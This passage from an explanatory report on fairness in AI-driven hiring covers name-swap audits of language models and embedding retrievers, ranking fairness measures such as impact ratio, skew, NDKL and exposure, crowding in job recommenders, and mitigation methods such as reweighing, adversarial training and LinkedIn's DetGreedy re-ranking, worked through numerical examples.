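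Only the pairs with split decisions affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which the White-named applicant got a yes and the Black-named one a no, c is the number with the opposite result, and N is the number of pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / N

With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, checks whether such a split could be chance:

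χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic for GPT-3.5-turbo is about 186, and a value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters measured among human recruiters at large American employers.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women, and two showed no gap. The table gives eight of the models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male names, negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female names, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The last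 column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of Black and White pairs with split decisions, (b + c) / N.

| Model | Release | Yes answers | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Split decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
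| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

A small gap in acceptance rates can mean a larger relative gap in rejection rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so a two-point difference means it rejected roughly 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones, which makes the first rate about a quarter higher.

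GPT-5.4-mini has almost no gap on either measure, so it passes by the usual standard, but the last column shows that it gave the two members of a pair different answers in 7.4% of cases. It favoured the White name 871 times and the Black name 904 times, so the errors nearly cancel out across groups, but individual applicants still missed callbacks. Some of this may be noise, because commercial models can give different answers to the same question even on settings meant to prevent it. Running each CV twice under the same name would show how much. Gemma 4 has a small but real gap in favour of Black names, and it gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs. Which model is fairer depends on whether one cares more about groups or about individuals.

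Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the panel, so it alone represents the older generation. Model size also seems to matter, since Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap in favour of Black names while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had none. They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause. Their figures give this little support if GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded, because the correlation between the two gaps is near zero (about −0.07) across the other twelve models with both results.

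Models from 2023 did not all favour men either. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The work began as a 2024 thesis, so newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The researchers added male names, female names, or neutral names with pronouns to 120 real, anonymous CVs from a range of industries. In separate queries, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what salary to offer.

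The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they usually rated women as better qualified. However, all but GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. In the worst case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for each dollar it offered men, though the gap averaged less than three cents across industries. Neither of two prompts meant to reduce bias worked consistently. The study's main measure of bias is one minus a p-value, which grows with the number of queries as well as the size of the difference, so the raw gaps are a better guide. They show that a model can favour women in hiring and men in pay. An audit of callback decisions alone would have missed the difference in pay.

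### Embeddings and machine-written CVs

Before a recruiting system makes yes-or-no decisions, a retrieval step compares embeddings to decide which candidates get a closer look. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan audited that step in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They put names typical of Black and White men and women on more than 500 public CVs, then checked which CVs three embedding models placed closest to each of 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. White names were significantly favored in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test. CV length and how common a name was also affected the results, which suggests that part of the apparent effect of race may come from unfamiliar text.

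These percentages are the share of tests with a significant difference, and they do not measure its size. A group could lose by a very small margin in 85% of tests. In retrieval, though, even a very small margin can put a profile below the cut-off.

Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), found that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves to CVs written by people or by other models, even when the content is of similar quality. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. Few applicants can know which model an employer uses. But if one or two models dominate both CV writing and screening, many applicants will match by luck, and those who write their own CVs, or pay a person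 for help, will lose places. The preference is not for a protected attribute, so a standard bias audit would not detect it, but it could still harm a protected group whose members use such tools less.

### Why the results disagree

These audits appear to conflict. Embedding models favoured White names and men, while recent chat models favoured Black names and women or showed no preference. GPT-3.5 favoured men in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but it belongs to a group of models that mostly favoured women in the audit by Gerszberg and colleagues. Part of the disagreement arises because the models differ by developer, size and date. In less than three years, OpenAI's models went from a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names to one of 0.61 in favour of Black names, and then to no clear gap. The bias in an employer's hiring tool may therefore change when the vendor switches the underlying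 model, even if the employer isn't told.

The form of the question matters just as much. Suppose a model scores two equally qualified applicants 0.81 and 0.80 only because their names differ. If the system accepts everyone above 0.5, both go through and a paired audit finds no gap. If the system ranks people, the first applicant always places above the second, and when they rank tenth and eleventh on a list that shows ten, the second is not shown. Yes-or-no audits can therefore understate the bias that the same model would produce in a ranking. Comparisons that force a choice between two CVs, like those in which Singaporean CVs typical of Chinese men did best, can instead overstate bias by turning a trivial preference into a clear win.

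A model's acceptance rate also affects the result. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 25% of applicants and GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. If a model accepts nearly everyone, an applicant's name can change few of its decisions. The same model might show a larger gap if told to shortlist only one applicant in ten, and recruiters usually work under that kind of limit.

Gao and colleagues gave each model the firm, the job title, the location and the date of the vacancy, but no duties or requirements. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model offered it and allowed a one-word answer. Commercial tools usually supply the whole vacancy, and often the recruiter's notes. A model that can check a CV against requirements might give less weight to the name. But the extra detail might also give the name more ways to influence the model's judgement, for instance of whether someone would fit a firm's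 culture. The experiment did not test either possibility, and its results hold only for a bare prompt and entry-level jobs. Earlier tests on chatbots had a different weakness. Gao and colleagues point out that a 2023 replication of the Boston and Chicago experiment, which found no detectable bias, used real CVs that differed in education and skills, which made the effect of the name hard to isolate.

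### What a name swap cannot detect

A paired test changes only the name on an application, which isolates the effect of the name. Its main limitation is that it misses gaps caused by other differences between groups. Suppose an employer's software rejects everyone without a university degree, and 40% of applicants from one group have a degree, compared with 25% from another. An auditor who submits pairs with identical education will find no gap, because the software treats both applications the same way. Among real applicants, though, 40% of the first group and 25% of the second get through. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the job needs a degree, which the test doesn't measure.

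The same holds for career gaps, thin profiles and addresses, which are identical for the two fictitious applicants but often differ between real ones. A name can suggest age and social class as well as ethnicity and sex, so a model that reacts to a name may be reacting to any of these.

Audits that use paired CVs also don't measure what happens before a CV arrives. Every applicant in Gao and colleagues' audit had, by design, heard of the vacancy and applied. A woman who never saw the mechanic's job on Facebook would not appear in any of the 48,048 gender pairs, and a fair screener later in the process would not help her.

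Finding those differences requires results for real applicants, broken down by group, at each stage of hiring. Outsiders can estimate these results for advertisements and public rankings, but only employers and vendors have them for screening, and they have little reason to publish them unless a law such as New York City's requires it.

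## What does it mean for a ranking of people or jobs to be fair?

An employer that has results for real applicants, broken down by group, still has to decide what to compare. Fabris and colleagues list 21 measures of fairness from research on hiring alone, and the same list of applicants can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. A small example can show how the main measures work.

Ten people apply for a job, six men (M) and four women (W), and software ranks them. The recruiter will contact the top five. Five of the ten are truly qualified, and the employer's target is 40% women.

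| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | M | M | M | W | M | M | W | M | W | W |
| Qualified | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Attention weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The weights in the last row matter only for measures that take account of position.

### Impact ratio and skew

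The impact ratio compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The recruiter contacts one of the four women (0.25) and four of the six men (0.667). The women's impact ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 0.375, so a woman on this list was a little more than a third as likely as a man to be contacted. An American rule of thumb treats any ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

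The difference between the rates, 42 percentage points here, is a poor measure when selection is rare, though some people prefer it because it is easier to grasp. If a platform shows a recruiter 0.1% of its male profiles and 0.01% of its female ones, the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but men are ten times as likely to appear.

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the measures LinkedIn adopted for its recruiter search. One is skew at k:

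skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k / group's target share)

Women hold one of the top five places and their target share is 40%, so their skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69. A skew of zero would mean that women had exactly their target share. The logarithm makes half the target (−0.69) and double the target (+0.69) equal in size and opposite in sign, but a reader has to undo it to learn that women got half the places intended for them. Skew compares a group with a chosen target, while the impact ratio compares it with the other people in the pool.

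Both measures depend on k. At k = 3, the skew is undefined because the list has no women and zero has no logarithm. At k = 7, the skew is −0.34. A vendor that can choose k after seeing the list can pick one that makes the list look fairer, so LinkedIn also applied a stricter test. A list counts as representative only if, at every cut-off, each group has at least its target share of the places, rounded down. The example list fails this test at ranks 3, 5, 6 and 8. By rank 5, for example, it should include at least two women but has only one.

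### One number for the whole list

Normalised discounted KL divergence, or NDKL, does away with the choice of k. KL divergence measures how far one set of proportions is from another and is zero when they match. NDKL calculates it for the top one, the top two and so on down the list, then averages the results with more weight on the top:

d(i) = sum over groups of share in top i × ln(share in top i / target share)

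NDKL = (1/Z) × sum over i of d(i) / log₂(i + 1)

Z is the sum of the weights, so the result is a weighted average. In the example, the top three are all men, and d is 0.51 at each of the first three cut-offs. It is 0.09 at the fifth and zero at the tenth. The NDKL is 0.27.

That number is hard to interpret. A score of zero is impossible because the first place must go to either a man or a woman. Even the well-mixed order M W M W M M W M W M scores 0.12. NDKL also doesn't show which group a ranking favors. The order M W W M W W M M M M, which puts women in three of the top four places, also scores 0.27. Fabris and colleagues add that giving a group extra places further down the list does not offset its absence higher up, and can make the score worse. An engineer can use NDKL to compare two versions of a system, but an employer who saw only the 0.27 wouldn't know which group had lost out.

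### Exposure

A cut-off treats the fifth applicant as fully seen and the sixth as invisible. Singh and Joachims argued in 2018 that fairness in a ranking should concern the attention each person receives, an argument that *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies to software that matches candidates with jobs. A common assumption is that attention falls with rank as in the table's last row:

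mean exposure = average of 1 / log₂(rank + 1) over the group's members

exposure ratio = one group's mean exposure / the other group's

Women's mean exposure is 0.339 and men's is 0.532, a ratio of 0.64. This looks much better than the impact ratio of 0.375 because the women at ranks 7, 9 and 10 receive some exposure. The impact ratio is the exposure ratio for a recruiter who gives the top k equal attention and never looks further.

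The right discount therefore depends on how recruiters behave, which few studies have measured. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose own recruiters search its database for candidates. On average, the recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23, so a cut-off of five or ten would describe their behaviour poorly.

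Exposure also differs between people who deserve the same amount. The qualified man at rank 1 gets twice the attention of the qualified man at rank 3. No fixed order can avoid this, but a system can even out exposure over time by changing the order from one search to the next.

### Equal opportunity, and changing one person's group

Equal opportunity considers only the qualified:

share of qualified people selected = qualified members of the group in the top k / all qualified members of the group

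All three qualified men are in the top five, but only one of the two qualified women is, a gap of 50 percentage points. The unqualified man at rank 2 has a place that should go to the qualified woman at rank 7. Swapping them would close the gap, raise the impact ratio to 1 and bring the skew to zero.

Newer measures adapt the paired tests of the previous section to rankings. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) changes the group a profile belongs to, runs the search again and compares the two ranks. If a woman at rank 7 rises to rank 4 when her profile is given a man's name, her shift is three places. The average size of the shifts measures how much group membership affects the ranking, and a separate correlation measures whether the shifts consistently favour one group. Neither measure needs a target share or a list of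 qualified candidates, which avoids some of the disputes below. But like other paired tests, these measures miss gaps that come from real differences between people's CVs.

### The value of the jobs recommended

With a job recommender, the question is what each group is shown. Fabris and colleagues found only one measure that follows a recommendation through to its consequences, the salary difference:

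salary difference = average wage of the jobs recommended to one group − the same for the other group

Suppose a platform recommends one job to each of our ten people, and the four women's jobs pay €35,000 on average while the six men's jobs pay €40,000. The women's average minus the men's is −€5,000. The published version of this measure compares men and women within an industry, so it cannot detect a system that steers women into industries where everyone earns less.

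Pay is also only part of what makes a recommendation useful. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* derives the value of a vacancy to a job seeker from two quantities. One is p, the chance that an application succeeds. The other is Δ, the amount by which the job beats the least attractive one the person would bother applying for at those odds:

value = p × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here σ is the spread of personal tastes that the system cannot observe. In an invented example with σ = 1, job A has Δ = 2 and a 5% chance of success, and job B has Δ = 1 and a 20% chance. The model predicts that the person would apply for A with probability 0.88 and for B with probability 0.73, so a system trained on applications puts A first. But the values are 0.11 for A and 0.26 for B, so ranking by value would put B first. Comparing groups by their clicks or applications could therefore miss a group whose members are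 repeatedly steered towards jobs where they are rejected. In the French experiments, the system trained on applications came fairly close to the best possible ranking on average, but some groups could still have had a larger loss.

### Why one list cannot pass every test

One swap fixed three measures in the example only because half the men and half the women were qualified. Suppose the woman at rank 7 were unqualified. A recruiter who contacted only the four qualified people would satisfy equal opportunity, but would select one woman in four and three men in six, an impact ratio of 0.5. To bring the ratio to 1, the recruiter would have to contact an unqualified woman or pass over qualified men. When groups differ in the share of their members who count as qualified, someone has to decide which measure to relax.

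Often nobody makes that decision. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a hiring system built from several suppliers' parts. The CV parser ignores protected attributes, the ranking software is designed for equal selection rates, and the employer sets a cut-off that meets the 0.8 rule. The combined system can still discriminate even though each part passes its own test.

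Combining the measures into one score does not help much. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) presents FairAware, a research dashboard for a job recommender. The dashboard gives an overall fairness score, such as 87%, from four measures that the user weights by importance, so two people with different priorities will see different scores for the same recommender.

### Which target share is right?

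In the example, women make up 40% of both the applicants (four of ten) and the qualified applicants (two of five). In real pools, the two shares rarely match. If the employer sets the target at women's share of the local workforce, and that share is 50%, the skew becomes −0.92. If the target is instead women's share of the people who meet the recruiter's criteria, and that share is only 20%, the same list has a skew of zero.

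A target based on the population has the advantage of including women who never applied, perhaps because they never saw the advertisement, but it means judging the ranking software partly on people it cannot rank. A target based on applicants is a fairer test of the software, but it leaves out everything that happened before they applied.

LinkedIn based its target on qualified candidates, meaning everyone who matched the recruiter's search. Geyik and colleagues argue that this is easy to explain and gives recruiters a consistent experience, since the top results have the same proportions as the talent pool. They also note that the kind of fairness depends on the target, with the qualified pool corresponding roughly to equal opportunity and the pool of all candidates to equal selection rates. The weakness of LinkedIn's choice is that it doesn't examine the recruiter's criteria. If a recruiter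 requires an unnecessary degree that women are less likely to have, the target for women falls and the list still meets it.

The Danish data show how much the pool matters. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men. When recruiters searched without the software's suggestions, the ratio was 0.81, measured against every CV available. This figure mixes how recruiters treat women with which vacancies came in, because an agency that receives many requests for electricians will contact more men. Kaya and Bogers therefore also compared men and women within 87 job categories:

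| Job category | Majority of CVs | Women's contact rate / men's |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 76% men | 0.37 |
| Mechanics and auto | 82% men | 0.62 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
| Executive management | 75% men | 1.39 |
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |
| Hairdressing and personal care | 63% women | 3.19 |

Men had the higher contact rate in about 85% of the categories, so the mix of vacancies does not explain the whole gap. But a category is only a rough stand-in for qualification. Kaya and Bogers leave a comparison based on structured qualifications to future work.

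### Can past hiring count as the truth?

Measuring equal opportunity requires a record of who was qualified, and an employer usually has only its own past decisions. Suppose a prejudiced manager underrated the woman at rank 7, so the records list her as unqualified. The woman at rank 4 is then the only qualified woman on file. The recruiter contacted her and all three qualified men, so the measure shows perfect equality, but only because the manager's prejudice removed the woman at rank 7 from the count of qualified women.

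Fabris and colleagues imagine a company that rejects the equal opportunity metric because these records arrive late, and instead monitors the impact ratio, which it can calculate the same day. They also describe checking the records with a regression that tests whether group membership still predicts the recorded outcome after controlling for education, experience and similar features. If it does, the recorded outcome is suspect. Passing this test doesn't rule out bias, because prejudice may also have affected a person's experience.

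In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform, on monitoring fairness after a system goes into use. Among other things, the platform required a transparent rule for when a candidate counts as qualified. A platform with more than ten million candidates cannot assess them one by one, so any such rule will be crude, and it will affect the fairness result as much as the ranking does.

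### Should a measure treat all groups alike?

If the recruiter in the example had contacted two-thirds of the women and a quarter of the men, the lower impact ratio would also be 0.375. Fabris and colleagues point out that the usual formula, which divides the worst-off group's rate by the best-off group's, does not show which group has historically faced discrimination. This matters in practice because most of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues audited favoured women.

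Supporters of a symmetrical measure can argue that a man who loses a place because of his sex suffers the same wrong as a woman would. Opponents can argue that women have already lost places through advertising, referrals and career gaps, so a small lead in the ranking may only restore balance. The opponents' argument is weaker when applied to a single stage, because the women who gain from the lead may not be the ones who lost out earlier. Geyik and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum for each group, because extra places for one group come from another, but they regard the minimum as more important. Whichever measure an employer chooses, it should report both the ratio and which group is behind.

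### Small and overlapping groups

One swap in the example changed the impact ratio from 0.375 to 1, so a single short list can establish little. A random ordering of the ten applicants would put at most one woman in the top five 26% of the time. For this reason, InfoJobs asked for a minimum number of candidates per group and an estimate of how reliable each result is.

Pooling many vacancies reduces the noise but can hide bias. If recruiters favour men for telecommunications jobs and women for hairdressing, the two biases can cancel out in an overall average. He and colleagues therefore want monitoring tools to separate averages over all candidates from averages over vacancies, and to report results by company, by job and for the whole platform.

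Overlapping groups create the opposite problem. Suppose the applicants at ranks 1, 2, 9 and 10 are over 50. The recruiter contacts two of the four older applicants and three of the six younger ones, so the impact ratio for age is exactly 1. But the recruiter has contacted both of the older men and neither of the older women. To detect this, an auditor has to treat each combination of sex and age as its own group, as LinkedIn's method allows. Three genders and three age bands make nine groups, many of which will be too small to measure for any one vacancy.

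### What the people involved mean by fairness

Fairness formulas rarely come from the people the rankings affect. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five representatives of employers.

When asked what fairness meant, most participants described treating individuals alike, so that anyone with the qualifications has the same chance, whatever their age, sex or origin. Kaya and Bogers turned this into a definition in which every qualified candidate has the same probability of being shown to recruiters and contacted. Some answers fit no ranking measure. Several job seekers wanted a proper rejection with reasons, and one recruiter said "fairness is also not wasting candidates time" with jobs they would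 never get.

The interviewers then described a search for a well-paid IT manager in which all the top results were men. Some people objected, but others assumed the men must be better qualified. None of the recruiters asked whether they would notice a skewed list themselves.

People changed their opinions when they had to say how they would check a list of 20 candidates. Many now wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified people. In their view, if five of 25 qualified candidates were women, about one in five of those contacted should be women. Kaya and Bogers later applied this measure, equal selection among the qualified, to Jobindex's data. Recruiters also stressed the order of the list, and one admitted to losing concentration around the twentieth CV. Only one person fully supported equal quotas.

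Some fairness concerns involved employers. A sales manager said that a small firm should be able to reach the same qualified candidates as a large one, and suspected that recruiters worked harder for famous brands. Kaya and Bogers suggest comparing the average number of candidates contacted for firms of different sizes. This is simple to calculate, but it doesn't measure the candidates' quality and assumes that the vacancies are alike. Staff pointed out that small firms often need generalists, while large ones want specialists.

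Fairness does not always require a ranking to follow customers' preferences. Staff recalled customers who wanted nobody near retirement, or no women with small children. One employee counted cultural fit as a qualification, which could reintroduce a preference for similar people. The interviewees agreed that qualifications come first, but not on what counts as a qualification, which limits how much their agreement settles.

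The study covers one agency in one country, seven of the nine job seekers were men, and few employers were willing to take part. In its recruitment survey, 30% of 246 job seekers said they had experienced unfair treatment, and they suspected age as the reason far more often than anything else, with sex second. Most of the audits described earlier tested race or sex.

### Crowding

A recommender can treat every group equally and still serve people badly by sending them all to the same jobs. Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues (2023) give an example in *ReCon* with four job seekers and four vacancies, where everyone's top two suggestions are jobs A and B. If everyone applies to both, A and B get four applications each and C and D get none, so at least two people end up without a job. This can happen even if each list, taken alone, is the best one for the person who receives it.

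Mashayekhi and colleagues use three measures of crowding. Coverage is the share of vacancies that appear in at least one person's suggestions, here two of four. The Gini index measures inequality between vacancies, from 0 when all appear equally often to nearly 1 when one vacancy takes everything, and here it is 0.5. Their congestion score is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

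congestion = (sum over vacancies of m × ln m) / ln(number of vacancies)

Here m is a vacancy's share of the recommendations, and vacancies that nobody sees add nothing to the sum. The score runs from −1, a perfectly even spread, to 0, where everyone sees the same job. Jobs A and B have half the recommendations each, so the score is −0.5. An even spread is not a goal in itself, because a random recommender would achieve it. *ReCon* therefore reports these scores alongside measures of relevance.

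A large Danish experiment suggests that crowding among applicants can cancel the benefits of job search advice. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022), Altmann, Glenny and colleagues worked with the public employment service to give unemployed people suggestions of alternative occupations, information about the number of vacancies in their field, or both. The trial covered about 92,000 people, and the share who received advice varied at random between regions. In regions where fewer than half received advice, those who got it worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year than the control group. In regions where more than three-quarters received it, the gain disappeared. Application records suggest this was because people with similar profiles had received similar advice and were competing with one another. Their shorter account for IZA World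 of Labor, *direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, puts the gain more cautiously, at over 5%. The advice concerned occupations, not single vacancies, so a system that names particular jobs might cause more crowding, or less if its designers plan for it.

People who received no advice were not worse off in the crowded regions, so the harm fell on those who followed it. This would be hard to detect with any measure that compares men with women or one ethnic group with another. Those measures also don't address the fairness question of who should get good advice if it stops working once everyone has it. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice to the people it helps most. Suggestions of other occupations mainly helped people whose own field had poor prospects, while vacancy information helped more in fields with many openings per job seeker.

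Platforms can also limit crowding for everyone. France's public employment service has used recommendations designed to avoid it, according to *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a study of school admissions in New York. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites field experiments in which matching became more efficient when applicants were shown how much competition they faced, or when the number of applications per opening was capped. A cap helps people who would have applied in vain, but it favours those who apply early.

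If many employers use the same software, they may also all pursue the same few candidates while equally good ones hear from nobody. Measuring coverage for people instead of vacancies, as the share of available job seekers who appear on at least one recruiter's list, can reveal this. An employer cannot calculate this share from its own lists alone, but a platform or a vendor with many customers can.

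## How can recommendations be made fairer, and at what cost?

A developer who finds an unfair gap can change the training data, the way the model learns, or the final list of recommendations. Earlier changes are less reliable because later steps can undo them.

### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to delete words that reveal a protected attribute, such as "she", "chairman" or the name of a women's college. This works if only a few words reveal it. On the Singaporean CVs that Tan and colleagues tested, deleting the languages would have hidden most of the clues to ethnicity, but the clues to gender were spread over several lines. Deleting every revealing line would soon remove qualifications too, such as the ability to speak Tamil, which a hotel may need in a receptionist.

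Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, point out that removing protected attributes sometimes causes unfair decisions. Suppose career gaps predict poor performance among an employer's men but not among its women, most of whom took time off to look after children. A model can learn to ignore the gap for women if it has data on each person's sex, but otherwise it will mark down women as well as men.

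Another remedy changes how much each group's records count. Suppose an employer's records show that it hired 240 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women. A developer can balance the sample by dropping 200 men at random, but the remaining records will still show hiring rates of about 40% for men and 20% for women, and the model will learn that difference. Balancing helps when a model has seen too few women to judge them accurately, but not when the labels record biased decisions, which Mujtaba and Mahapatra list as a separate cause of bias.

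Reweighing, a standard method, deals with the labels by giving each record a weight:

weight = number expected if hiring did not depend on sex / actual number

The employer hired 320 of 1,000 applicants, or 32%. At that rate it would have hired 128 of the 400 women, so each of the 80 women it did hire gets a weight of 128/80, or 1.6.

| Past applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
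| Men hired | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |
| Men rejected | 360 | 1.13 | 408 |
| Women hired | 80 | 1.60 | 128 |
| Women rejected | 320 | 0.85 | 272 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a hiring rate of 32%. But the weights don't correct the employer's choice of which women to hire. If the employer hired only women without career gaps, each of those 80 records now counts 1.6 times, and the model may learn that preference more strongly than before. Reweighing also treats the whole difference in hiring rates as unfair, even if part of it comes from a licence the job requires.

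### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training leaves the data alone and tries to keep group membership out of the embeddings that represent people's CVs. The engineer trains two models together. One learns to recommend jobs from the embeddings. The other, the adversary, learns to guess each person's sex from the same embeddings. Training then adjusts the embeddings to make this quantity as small as possible:

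training loss = recommendation error − λ × adversary's error

The number λ sets how much accuracy the engineer is willing to give up to hide people's sex. The loss is the recommendation error minus λ times the error of an adversary trying to guess their sex. In an invented example, one version of the embeddings has a recommendation error of 0.50 and an adversary's error of 0.40. Another has a recommendation error of 0.53 and an adversary's error of 0.69, the same as if the adversary had tossed a coin. With λ = 0, the first version has the lower loss. With λ = 0.2, the losses are 0.42 and 0.39, so the engineer would choose the second version and accept 0.03 more recommendation error.

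Clara Rus, Jeffrey Luppes and colleagues applied this method to job recommendation in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022). Their system recommended jobs with significantly lower salaries to women than to men when it used ordinary embeddings, but the gap disappeared when it used adversarially trained ones. This is encouraging, though the result covers only the salaries of recommended jobs, not what people went on to earn.

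Even if the adversary can't predict sex from an embedding, a stronger classifier might, so it helps to train a new classifier on the finished embeddings as a check. Adversarial training can also obscure real qualifications. Nursing experience strongly predicts sex, so a high adversarial weight λ pushes the model to discount it even when the vacancy is for a nurse. An advantage of adversarial training is that it needs data on people's sex only during training, while re-ranking by group needs it for every search.

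### Adjusting the scores

Software can also correct scores after training. Behzad, Devic and colleagues explain in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) that the relevance score in LinkedIn's recruiter search combines estimates of whether a candidate is qualified and whether the candidate will respond. The second estimate can disadvantage women even if the first is fair. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), LinkedIn's matching once referred more men than women for open roles because it favoured people likely to apply or respond, and men often pursue new jobs more aggressively. The company built a second AI program to counteract this bias.

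Suppose a man and a woman each have a 0.8 chance of being qualified, and the software estimates that he has a 50% chance of replying and she has a 40% chance. If it multiplies the two probabilities, he scores 0.40 and she scores 0.32. Rescoring could use the average reply rate of 45% for both, which gives each of them 0.36. If the original estimates were right, the recruiter will send some extra messages that go unanswered.

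The original scores were already fair by another standard, predictive parity, which requires that people with the same score reply and suit the job equally often, whatever their group. If 32% of the women and 32% of the men who score 0.32 do so, the model meets this standard, even though women still rank lower. A developer has to decide whether a real difference in reply rates justifies showing recruiters fewer women.

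### DetGreedy, step by step

Re-ranking ignores the reasons for a skewed list and changes the order directly. The best-documented method in recruiting is DetGreedy (short for "deterministic greedy"), which Geyik and colleagues developed for LinkedIn's recruiter search. It needs a score and a group for every candidate and a target share for every group. It fills the list from the top, and at each place k it does the following:

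1. It calculates each group's minimum, which is k times the target share rounded down, and its maximum, which is the same number rounded up.
2. If any group has fewer people on the list than its minimum, it adds the highest-scoring person left in those groups.
3. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring person left in any group that is still below its maximum.

In the previous section's example of ten applicants, six men and four women with a target of 40% women, the women were originally at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10.

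| Place | Minimum number of women | Women already placed | Best man and best woman left (original rank) | Person added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 and 4 | 4 (woman) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 and 7 | 7 (woman) |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 and 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 and 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 8 and 9 | 9 (woman) |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 8 and 10 | 8 |
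| 10 | 4 | 3 | none and 10 | 10 (woman) |

The men's minimum and both maximums do not affect the ranking here. The new order is 1, 2, 4, 3, 7, 5, 6, 9, 8, 10, and the recruiter still contacts the first five.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.375 | 1 |
| Women's skew at 5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| NDKL | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Exposure ratio, women to men | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Qualified women contacted | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
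| Qualified men contacted | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The impact ratio and the skew are now perfect, but the equal opportunity gap has gone from 50 percentage points in favour of men to 33 points in favour of women. The recruiter still contacts four qualified people and one unqualified man, so the list is no worse for the employer. The only person who loses out is the qualified man at rank 5, who drops to sixth and is no longer contacted. The unqualified man at rank 2 keeps his place because DetGreedy ranks people within each group by score. Swapping him with the woman at rank 7, as described earlier, would have avoided this, but it requires knowing who is qualified.

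Exposure barely improves because DetGreedy adds a woman only when the minimum requires it, at places 3, 5, 8 and 10. The resulting ratio of 0.73 is the lowest that the minimums allow on this list. If the women had higher scores, they could take places 1, 3, 6 and 8 within the same limits, and the ratio would be 1.37. An employer therefore can't rely on DetGreedy to make exposure fairer.

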